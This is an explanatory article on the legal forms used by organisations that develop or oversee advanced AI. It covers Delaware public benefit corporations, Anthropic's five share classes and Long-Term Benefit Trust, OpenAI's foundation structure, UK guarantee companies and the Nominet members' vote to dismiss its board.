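# Legal forms for organisations that govern advanced AI: share companies, guarantee companies and associations

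## What a legal form settles, and which forms AI organisations use

A legal form is a type of entity that the law recognises, such as a company, an association, a foundation or a trust. Each country's law offers founders a short list of forms to choose from. The choice largely determines who the organisation's members are, who can dismiss its board, who has a claim on its money and which outsiders can hold it to its purpose. Organisations that build, test or write standards for advanced AI choose from the same list as any other organisation. Some have combined several forms to get a result that no single form gives.

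### Legal persons, members and boards

Most forms create a legal person, an entity that can own property, sign contracts, employ staff and go to court in its own name. According to the Charity Commission for England and Wales's guide *Charity types*, an unincorporated charity, which is not a legal person, cannot sign contracts in its own name, other people must hold its land for it, and its trustees, who run it, are personally liable for what it does.

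Suppose ten researchers run an AI benchmark together, rent £200,000 of computing time and then cannot pay for it. If they are an informal group, the supplier can pursue the individuals who made the contract. If they have set up a company and it rented the computing time, the supplier can claim only against the company, and bears any loss that the company's money does not cover.

Lawyers call this protection limited liability because it limits how much the members can lose. In the United Kingdom, shareholders can lose what they put into the business, as the government's guide *Set up a private limited company* explains. A company without shares instead has guarantors, who promise to pay a fixed amount, often £1, if the company cannot pay its debts.

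A member, in the legal sense, is a person or body with rights under the organisation's constitution, usually including a vote on who sits on the board and on the rules. In a share company the members are the shareholders. The word is used more loosely in everyday speech. A museum "member" with free entry seldom has a vote, and a firm that pays a membership fee to an AI consortium may or may not have one. Directors sit on the board. They run the organisation or supervise those who do, and owe it legal duties. One person can be both a member and a director, and a UK company can have a single shareholder who is also its only director.

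The constitution is the document or set of documents that sets out an organisation's purpose, its members' rights and how directors are appointed and removed. Its name depends on the legal form and the country. A UK company has articles of association, a US corporation has a charter (also called a certificate or articles of incorporation) and bylaws, continental European associations and foundations have statutes, and a trust has a deed. Control of an organisation depends on who can amend this document as well as who appoints the board, because an amendment can change the rules on appointment. Amending the constitution and choosing the board often require different majorities. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, members can remove a director by a simple majority of votes, but they need three quarters to change the articles.

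### Labels that are not forms

"Charity" and "tax-exempt" are legal statuses added to an organisation's legal form. OSCR's *Have you chosen your charity's legal form?* (2025), guidance from the Scottish charity regulator, describes the legal form as the structure that then becomes a charity. In England and Wales that structure can be a company, an unincorporated association, a trust or a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), a corporate form that Parliament designed for charities. Two guarantee companies can therefore have nearly the same voting rules while only one is a charity, with a charity's duties and tax reliefs.

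In the United States, state law determines whether an organisation is a nonprofit, and federal law determines whether it is exempt from federal income tax, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. Nonprofit status under state law does not bring the federal exemption with it, and most organisations have to apply. Applicants can take several legal forms, and the IRS's *Exempt organizations* lists the founding document each must send in: articles of incorporation for a corporation, articles of organization for a limited liability company, a constitution or articles for an association, and a trust agreement or declaration for a trust.

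Not every tax-exempt organisation is a charity. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2015, updated August 2026) counts more than thirty types of exempt organisation, including trade associations and social clubs, and warns that people use "tax-exempt", "nonprofit" and "charitable" interchangeably.

"Nonprofit" is the most ambiguous of these words because it has two uses. It generally describes a rule about money, which can apply to a company, an association or a trust. In American state law, it is also part of the name of a legal form, the nonprofit corporation.

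The terms "benefit corporation" and "B Corp", both used for companies that promise to do good while making a profit, are also confused. A benefit corporation is a type of entity under US state law. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Delaware version, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A B Corp is any business certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit, and as the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* points out, a business can be certified without being a benefit corporation.

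Companies can also drop the benefit designation, sometimes unnoticed. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit, became a benefit corporation the next month and dropped that status in May 2024. It continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until May 2025. An organisation's register entry and constitution are better evidence of its form than its own description.

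### The non-distribution constraint

The non-distribution constraint makes an organisation nonprofit. The organisation may charge for its work and end the year with a surplus, but it must spend that surplus on its purpose and may not pay it out to the people who control it. It may pay reasonable salaries.

The best-known explanation of why founders would accept the non-distribution constraint, and why customers might prefer it, comes from the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Hansmann argued that ordinary markets work when buyers can compare offers beforehand, agree clearly on what they will get, and check afterwards that they got it. He used the term contract failure for transactions that don't meet these conditions. For example, a donor who pays a relief agency to feed strangers overseas never sees the food. An ordinary business could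 take $100, deliver $60 of food and pass $40 to its owners without the donor knowing. Under the non-distribution constraint, nobody can collect the $40 as profit, so the agency has less reason to hold the food back and the donor can give with more confidence. The same reasoning covers buyers who cannot judge quality, such as families choosing a nursing home for a confused relative.

Hansmann thought this protection had two drawbacks: managers who cannot share in a surplus have less reason to keep costs down, and a body that cannot pay dividends cannot sell shares to investors. The second drawback has mattered a great deal in AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to help "scale our research and deployment efforts", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

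Critics have attacked the theory from two sides. Ira Ellman argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* that Hansmann had treated donors and customers alike, though they need different things. Ellman thought contract failure could help to explain nonprofits that depend on gifts. He thought nonprofits that serve their own customers, which he called mutual benefit nonprofits, solve a different problem and should have a different body of law. The distinction also applies to AI. An industry forum that companies join to share safety research is more like a club than a relief agency, because its members can see for themselves what they get for their fees.

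The other objection disputes that nonprofits deserve more trust at all. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, finds that they are not generally more trustworthy than firms. It rejects the theory's comparison of what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. One reason to be wary of that comparison is that a manager tempted to cheat weighs the gain against the likely loss, and the nondistribution constraint can reduce both. A nonprofit manager cannot take the savings as profit, but also owns no shares that will fall in value when customers find out.

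Hansmann's argument probably still holds best in his original case, where donors cannot see what their money buys. A body that tests AI models is a harder case. As with Hansmann's donors, the public cannot check the quality of the work, and the ban on distributing profits stops the tester's controllers from paying themselves what they save by testing less thoroughly. But the ban does not remove the influence of a developer that pays for the test and wants a good result, or prevent a nonprofit developer from releasing a dangerous model out of ambition or haste. Those risks depend on who appoints the board and what its duties are, which vary between legal forms.

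### Five forms, and an American one that fits none of them

A company limited by shares sells shares to its members, and each share can carry a vote, a right to dividends and a claim on whatever is left when the company closes. Unless the company's constitution provides otherwise, members who buy more shares get more of all three. This is the usual form for a business that needs investors. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a share company whose directors must also weigh a public benefit.

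A company limited by guarantee has members but no shares. It usually gets its money from grants, donations or membership fees and puts any surplus back into its work. Each member normally has one vote, regardless of wealth. English charities set up as companies nearly always take this form.

An association is formed when people or organisations agree to pursue a common purpose, and its highest authority is the meeting of its members. German law makes an association a legal person once it is registered, but English law does not treat an unincorporated association as a legal person.

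In continental Europe, a foundation is a fund of assets that a founder has dedicated to a purpose and placed under a board. It usually has no members who could dismiss the board, and a public authority typically supervises it instead. English law has a similar form, the foundation CIO, which is a charity whose only members are its trustees.

In a trust, trustees hold property for named people or for a stated purpose, under the terms of a deed. A traditional trust is not a legal person, so the trustees own the property in their own names, though not for their own benefit. The best-known example in AI is Anthropic's trust. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of its stock that gives them the power to elect and remove directors.

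The American nonprofit corporation does not match any of these forms exactly. Like a guarantee company, it is a corporation without shareholders. Its founders can give it voting members who elect the board, which makes it work much like an association. They can also leave out members and let the directors choose their own successors, which makes it resemble a continental foundation, although it needs no founding endowment. Who can dismiss the board can therefore differ between two nonprofit corporations from the same state, and only their charters and bylaws will show who holds that power.

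The word "foundation" adds to the confusion because any organisation in the United States can use it in its name, and "private foundation" is also a tax category. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation but not a private foundation, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### Developers, and the bodies around them

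Organisations govern AI in two ways. Developers decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it, and those decisions take effect at once because the developer owns the model. Other bodies write standards, run tests or oversee someone else's work. Unless backed by a law or contract, their decisions matter only as far as developers and governments choose to follow them.

The table gives the legal forms of eleven organisations. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, share a row. The entry for Anthropic is based on its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The entries for the two OpenAI bodies describe their position after the October 2025 restructuring.

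| Organisation | Legal form | Country | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, PBC | Share company (public benefit corporation) | United States | Shareholders; a trust elects most of the board | Developer |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Share company (public benefit corporation) | United States | Shareholders; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board | Developer |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit corporation | United States | None; its board governs it | Controls OpenAI Group and makes grants |
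| Google DeepMind | Share company within Google | United Kingdom | Google's parent group | Developer |
| LAION | Registered association | Germany | People who join | Publishes open datasets and models |
| Alan Turing Institute | Guarantee company with charitable status | United Kingdom | At its founding in 2015, five universities and a research council | Research in AI and data science |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nonprofit corporation | United States | Large AI developers | Shares safety research and practice |
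| MLCommons | Nonprofit corporation | United States | Mainly companies and universities | Publishes benchmarks for speed and safety |
| ISO | Association | Switzerland | National standards bodies, one per country | International standards, including for AI |
| CEN and CENELEC | Two international non-profit associations | Belgium | National standards bodies and electrotechnical committees | European standards, including for the EU's AI Act |

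Large developers are overwhelmingly share companies. The Future of Life Institute's index also lists Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and records each simply as a for-profit company. The obvious reason is that a share company can raise money by selling shares, which an association or a guarantee company does not have. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind has stayed a share company inside Google, although its leaders once planned to turn it into a guarantee company.

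A standards body, by contrast, has to persuade rival companies and governments to adopt its standards, and they are more likely to do so if they, or bodies that represent them, had a vote. This favours legal forms with members, but the firms a standard is supposed to restrain may then dominate the meetings where it is written.

Some bodies in this field have no separate legal form. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, inside a ministry in 2023. It therefore had no members or constitution of its own, and ministers could reorganise it like any other part of a department.

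A single name can cover several entities. "OpenAI" can mean the OpenAI Foundation, which is a nonprofit, or OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that sells ChatGPT. When OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Yet the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can replace them at any time. Anthropic's structure includes a company, a trust and a limited liability company that belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders. The trust uses its shares to elect a majority of the board. The co-founders' company was to receive one share that carries no right to dividends but has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

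## Companies limited by shares: separating votes from money and writing in a public purpose

In a company limited by shares, people who invest more money normally get more votes. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI Group, gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 shares and seven board seats. Under the usual voting rules, an investor who owns 501 shares can fill all seven seats, even if every other shareholder objects. That investor can usually also dismiss directors without giving a reason. Founders who sell more than half of their company to pay for computing power therefore sell control of it too.

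The default law also limits what directors may do. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence adopted by the two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site they wanted to run mainly as a community service. The defence was aimed at eBay, which owned more than a quarter of the shares. The court held that directors of a for-profit company could not use it to protect a policy that openly rejected maximising value for shareholders. Directors still have considerable freedom in ordinary business, since courts rarely overrule a choice that could plausibly benefit shareholders later. A laboratory could defend most safety testing on that ground, but would find it harder to defend giving up a large profit purely for the public's sake.

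Founders can change these defaults in two ways, and Anthropic uses both. They can change the directors' duties by making the company a public benefit corporation, and change who chooses the directors by creating separate classes of shares.

### Writing a purpose into the charter

Delaware's rules for PBCs date from 2013 and are in sections 361 to 368 of the statute. Section 362 requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders.

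Companies write this purpose themselves and can make it very general. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's charter that a researcher had obtained from the state of Delaware. In the 2021 version, the company's purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced those words with "for the long term benefit of humanity". It is hard to think of a product decision that either wording would clearly forbid.

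The directors' main duty is to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Suppose a PBC has a new model ready, its testers ask for two more months, and the delay would cost $500 million in sales. The directors may approve the delay for the public's sake, even if shareholders never get the money back, or they may refuse it, because the statute does not rank or weight the three interests.

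Section 365 protects directors whichever way they decide. They meet their duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. The people whom the company affects gain no right to sue, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The duty therefore mainly allows directors to put safety ahead of profit if they already want to, and puts little pressure on those who do not.

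Section 366 also requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement covers the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although a charter can require both.

Anthropic does more than this minimum. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) promised to publish a new edition every year and included a closing commentary from its trust. The company assessed itself against five goals that it chose, ranging from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Much of the evidence in the foreword is useful work that people have done with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, such as finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely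 used software. This is evidence that the product benefits the public, but to judge whether the directors met their balancing duty, a reader would need cases in which purpose and profit conflicted and an account of what the directors did.

A company can adopt PBC status when it is founded or later, by amending its charter. Until July 2020, an existing company needed the approval of holders of two thirds of its voting shares to adopt or drop the status. Shareholders who objected to a conversion could often make the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. Delaware's legislature removed both rules that year. Adopting or dropping the status now follows the general rule for charter amendments, under which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless the charter requires more.

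Because the voting threshold for abandoning a public purpose is low, an AI developer's purpose is secure only while enough votes support it. The distribution of votes therefore matters at least as much as the wording of the charter.

### Splitting votes from money

A charter can create classes of shares that carry votes and claims on profits in different proportions. The most common version is the dual-class company, in which the public buys shares with one vote each and the founders keep shares with ten. Founders who own 10% of such a company have about 53% of the votes. If they sell down to 5%, they have about 34% of the votes and lose majority control.

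Dual-class companies have become common on American stock markets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with two classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed slightly. Investors are more likely to accept weak voting rights in companies that they already expect to do well, so this difference does not prove that founder control improves results.

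Anthropic has gone further than the usual dual-class design. It has five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits. The company set out this structure in its S-1 filing in October 2026, and it took effect when the company listed on the stock market the following month.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other shareholders | One per share, but together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
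| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors; no general vote | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

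The public can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion of these shares sold at $83 each, including those under the underwriters' option. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of them and the company sold the rest, as Anthropic (2026) had set out two days earlier. The buyers paid about $93.5 billion in total, but they cannot elect any directors while the founders are united.

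Class N shares keep large suppliers from voting. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company's stock and Google's at 13.4%, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. Both stakes are entirely in Class N. With one vote per share, they would have made Amazon and Google two of the most powerful shareholders. If either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain a vote.

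Suppliers that hold shares without votes can still have leverage over a company through their contracts as its lenders or landlords. Zinner explains that suppliers' agreements with Anthropic govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to put pressure on the company.

Class F gives the founders a fixed percentage of the vote, however little of the company they own. According to Lichtenberg, the seven co-founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2% in total. If they held ordinary ten-vote shares, that stake would carry about 17% of the votes, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1%, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

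Founders can also give away shares without reducing their influence over the remaining 49.9%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts Anthropic filed in October include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, its chief executive, vote the shares of two charities.

### Electing Anthropic's board

The trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those four seats needs a further approval. Shareholders elect the other three by general vote. The founders' share carries 50.1% of that vote, so it decides all three elections even if every Class A share is cast the other way. The filing includes a warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

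Outside investors had more say over the board before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the arrangement in early October. Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Holders of preferred stock, the class that venture investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. Preferred holders no longer have a separate seat, and all three seats now depend on the general vote.

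If a majority of the seven founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the other shareholders may then decide the outcome. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the founders remain in the company that holds it, whereas the trust's share has no such condition.

The trust's majority also depends on all four of its seats being filled. In early October 2026 one was vacant, after the technology executive Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors the trust had elected and three it had not, and loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie.

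The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. When Anthropic filed its final prospectus, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. The trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

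### Selling the company

Under Delaware's default rules, a merger or a sale of nearly all of a company's assets needs approval from the board and from the holders of a majority of the voting shares. When all seven seats on Anthropic's board are filled, the three directors elected by shareholders would need at least one of the trust's four directors to reach a majority. In the shareholder vote that followed, the founders' votes would normally be decisive. Either the founders or the trust's directors, if they vote together, can therefore stop such a deal.

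A hostile bidder could not bypass the board by buying shares on the market. Even if it acquired every Class A share, it would have 49.9% of the general vote and no power over the trust's four seats.

The trust does not vote on a merger, because Class T has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. It can act only through the directors it elects and removes. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain steps, including a transfer of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model. loops assumes that this was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

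PBC status affects the price the board may accept. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control, they must generally seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders, a rule from the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 *Revlon* decision. The directors of a PBC must balance the three interests even in such a sale. They could in principle choose a lower bidder with a better safety record, if they could give sound reasons.

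### Ending the trust's powers

Under Delaware law, if a charter amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class normally have to consent, even if they have no vote on anything else. The trust owns the only Class T share, so under this rule it could veto an attempt to abolish its right to elect directors. Anyone who wanted to remove the trust's powers against its will would need a previously agreed way round this veto.

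When Anthropic designed the trust, it included what it called "failsafe" provisions, under which sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A critic who had obtained the charter from Delaware reported the voting thresholds for such changes in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but concluded that most of the earlier questions about the trust remained open.

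In the charter in force in early October 2026, however, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Later that month, just before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

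On October 26 Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its S-1. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have a formal say through Class E stock, which carries a vote on specified protections, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Rijo reports that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a competitor.

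The founders' 50.1% is therefore not enough on its own to remove the trust. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in Tech Policy Press on the day trading began, likewise describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree. The article also quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who calls the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen".

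If enough founders leave, the Class F share lapses and the general vote passes to Class A holders. That vote would still fill only three seats, and the trust would keep its four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains why Anthropic added a trust to the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. The company wanted to commit itself to safety while still making profits for investors. PBC status allows directors to pursue the public benefit alongside profit, but ordinary shareholders would still choose those directors. A trust with no financial stake can choose directors who are willing to use that freedom.

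The company prepared the founders' Class F share to help protect its leaders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to two people familiar with the plans cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Some critics had seen that pressure as the main danger. In June 2026, months before the filing, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported such a warning from Harvard Law. The Class F share largely meets this objection while it lasts, because public investors cannot win a general vote against united founders.

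It does so by giving more power to the people who run the company. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The trust is the main check on them that does not depend on their own votes, and the critics doubt its strength for two reasons.

One concern is the choice of trustees. The founders helped to select the original ones, and Frazier calls reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, with too little focus on AI safety. The current membership gives that view some support, since Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but the four trustees made their names in global health, national security, economics and physics. They may still be good judges of character and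 competence, which is much of what choosing directors involves.

The other doubt is that the founders and employees could together use the override to stop the trust's directors from slowing down a profitable product. They would have the most to lose from a slowdown. In the override's defence, employees of an AI company have great power whatever its charter provides. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A formal vote at least sets a procedure and a threshold for a power that staff can otherwise exercise by threatening to resign. Even so, the trust is much better protected against outside shareholders than against founders and employees acting together.

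The trustees are also several steps removed from the most important safety decision, whether to release a dangerous model. According to Popular AI, the S-1 expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They choose the directors, who supervise the executives who run the business. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the release decision to go to the board. By contrast, under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release.

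## Companies limited by guarantee: members without shares

A company limited by guarantee has members but no shares, which separates voting rights from financial interests from the start. Anthropic needed five classes of stock to separate them. Section 3 of the Companies Act 2006 defines the form by its members' guarantee, the small sum, often £1, that each member agrees to contribute if the company is wound up. The Act sets default rules on voting and dismissal, but founders can change many of them in the articles.

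### Joining, leaving and the £1 promise

The first members are the people who sign the memorandum of association. In this short document, section 8 requires them to state that they wish to form a company and agree to become members. Founders of a share company must also take at least one share each. Founders of a guarantee company instead file a statement of the sum they promise. A member's promise lasts for a year after they leave, but then covers only debts from before they left and the costs of winding up.

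These sums give creditors almost no security. If a company with 100 members, each guaranteeing £1, collapses owing £200,000, the guarantees bring in £100. Suppliers and lenders have to rely on what the company owns.

Until December 1980, founders in Great Britain could combine a guarantee with share capital. No new company can have both, according to the official notes to Part 1 of the Act. The Act also treats any clause that divides the company's undertaking into "shares or interests" as a provision for share capital, so founders cannot create tradable stakes by calling them something else.

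People who join later become members when they agree to join and the company enters their names in its register. The articles determine who may apply. *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* contains default articles for guarantee companies, which apply where founders have not written their own. Under these defaults, the directors must approve every application. A member can resign with seven days' notice but cannot transfer the membership, which ends when the member dies. The model articles contain no procedure for expelling a member, so founders who want one have to add it.

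Because a member cannot sell a membership, nobody can take over a guarantee company by buying up votes. But directors who control admissions can influence who votes on whether to dismiss them. Suppose an AI benchmarking body has 20 members and 12 of them want to dismiss the board. If the directors first admit five allies, the 12 lose the vote by 13 to 12 instead of winning it by 12 to 8. They could ask a court to cancel the admissions, because directors may not use their powers for an improper purpose, but they would have to prove why the directors admitted the five. Founders can reduce the risk by writing objective admission criteria into the articles or by letting the existing members decide on admissions.

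### Votes, dismissals and entrenched clauses

Section 284 gives each member one vote by default, so a university that pays in £5 million a year has the same voting power as a researcher who pays nothing. Founders can change this in the articles by weighting votes by fees paid or by creating classes of member with different rights.

Section 168 lets members dismiss a director by ordinary resolution (a simple majority), even before the director's term ends. The same rule applies to share companies. LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?*, a law firm's guide, explains that no article or agreement can exclude this power. The members must give 28 days' notice and vote at a meeting, since a written resolution does not count. According to the official note on the section, the meeting is required to protect the director's right to be heard. Members with 5% of the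 votes can require an unwilling board to call one.

Articles can still make it hard for members to remove a director. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), the House of Lords upheld articles that tripled a director's votes on any resolution to dismiss him. According to a commentary on Mondaq, directors of share companies can block their own removal in this way if they hold enough shares. A guarantee company could do the same by giving a founder extra votes as a member. Whether members control the board therefore depends on the voting clauses as well as the statute.

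Changing the articles requires a special resolution under section 283, which needs three-quarters of the vote. If 100 members vote, 51 can dismiss the board, but any 26 can block a change to the articles. Founders can further protect chosen clauses by entrenching them, which means setting a stricter condition for changing them than the 75% vote. For example, an AI safety body might require 90% of its members to approve any change to its purpose.

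Members can still change an entrenched clause if they all agree. That is close to impossible in a company with a thousand members, but three members could do it in one short meeting. Founders of a small company can deal with this by making an independent outsider a member, such as a university or a charity with a similar purpose, so that the others cannot reach unanimity without it. If the articles require the outsider's consent without making it a member, the members can remove that requirement by unanimous agreement.

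### Why the form is not nonprofit by nature

UK law does not require a guarantee company to be a nonprofit. The Companies Act invalidates any clause that gives someone other than a member a right to share in the company's profits, which would make little sense if members could not share in them either. Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee* does describe most guarantee companies as not-for-profit, and names charities, clubs and community projects as typical users.

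A guarantee company can distribute its surplus to its members unless its articles forbid it. If five AI developers set up such a company to test one another's models and it ends the year with a surplus of £500,000, they can arrange for it to pay each of them £100,000. The model articles don't forbid such payments. They also don't state a purpose, so a company whose founders adopt them unchanged can do anything lawful.

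A ban on distributions by a guarantee company has to come from its articles or from charitable status. If the ban rests on the articles alone, members with 75% of the votes can repeal it unless the founders entrenched it. Parliament also created the community interest company, a variant for social enterprises with its own limits on payments.

A guarantee company may leave "Limited" out of its name if it is a charity, or if it has objects such as promoting science or education and its articles forbid dividends and direct any remaining assets to a similar body. A name without "Limited" can therefore be a clue that a company is a nonprofit, but many nonprofits keep the word.

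Since 2010, Australia's Corporations Act has forbidden guarantee companies to pay dividends to their members, whatever their constitutions provide. The ban covers only dividends, so readers still have to check a company's constitution to see who would receive its assets when it closes.

### Whose benefit the directors must serve

Section 172 of the Companies Act gives every UK company director a duty that varies with the company's purpose. Ordinarily, under subsection (1), directors must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. They must also have regard to other matters, including long-term consequences, employees, suppliers, the community and the environment.

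The government's notes on the duty call this approach "enlightened shareholder value". The directors consider the people on the list as part of their work to benefit the members. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, by contrast, may put the public first.

Under subsection (2), if a company has purposes other than its members' benefit, the directors' duty to promote success for the members becomes a duty to achieve those purposes. In the earlier example, a two-month testing delay would cost a laboratory $500 million in sales. If the laboratory's only purpose were the safe development of AI, its directors would have no separate duty to protect the members' profits. They would ask whether the delay served that purpose better than whatever the $500 million could have paid for. A company can also have mixed purposes, since subsection (2) applies "where or to the extent that" a company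 has purposes beyond its members' benefit.

Which version of the directors' duty applies depends on the company's purpose, not its legal form. A share company can write a public purpose into its articles and come under subsection (2). A guarantee company that exists to serve its members comes under subsection (1). If AI developers set one up as an industry association to advance their common interests, its directors would have to promote the developers' benefit and treat the public as one of several matters to consider.

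Both versions give directors wide discretion, because the test is whether they honestly believe their decision will work. A court will not normally replace their judgement with its own. Members who disagree with a decision usually do better to dismiss the directors than to sue them.

### Nominet: members dismiss a board

Nominet, a guarantee company, runs the registry of internet addresses that end in .uk. Its members are largely registrars, the firms that sell those addresses to the public. By early 2021 many members believed the company had strayed from running the registry. Domain Name Wire's *Vote to shakeup Nominet passes* (2021) describes their complaint that it had expanded into security, radio spectrum and other unrelated businesses. They forced a meeting on March 22 to vote on removing five directors, including the chair and the chief executive.

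The chair, Mark Wood, had urged members to reject the proposal. In a message that Fudzilla published in part, Wood warned that the company would lose its most experienced leaders, that the campaigners had no credible alternative plan, and that the government might question whether Nominet's governance was fit for purpose.

Civica Election Services' *Report of Voting* (2021) gives the official count:

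| | For removal | Against removal |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes | 2,432,105 | 2,179,477 |
| Share of valid vote | 52.74% | 47.26% |
| Members voting | 740 | 632 |

Turnout was 53.5% of the 2,564 members who could vote. The chief executive, Russell Haworth, had resigned before the meeting, and the vote removed the other four.

Nominet had replaced the default of one vote per member with votes in proportion to the number of addresses each member managed, up to a cap of 3% of all votes (Murphy, 2021, *Motion to fire five Nominet directors passes in tight vote*). Murphy thought that a handful of larger registrars had swung the result. This is plausible, because a member at the cap had at least 138,000 votes and the margin was about 253,000, so one such member could have reversed the result by changing sides. A majority of the members who voted also supported the campaigners, who would therefore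 have won under the default rule too.

With 52.74% of the vote, the campaigners had the simple majority the Act requires to dismiss four directors, but they were far short of the 75% needed to rewrite Nominet's articles. Nominet did not put to the vote their request to add two named people to the board. The Act lets members dismiss directors, but their power to choose new ones depends on the articles.

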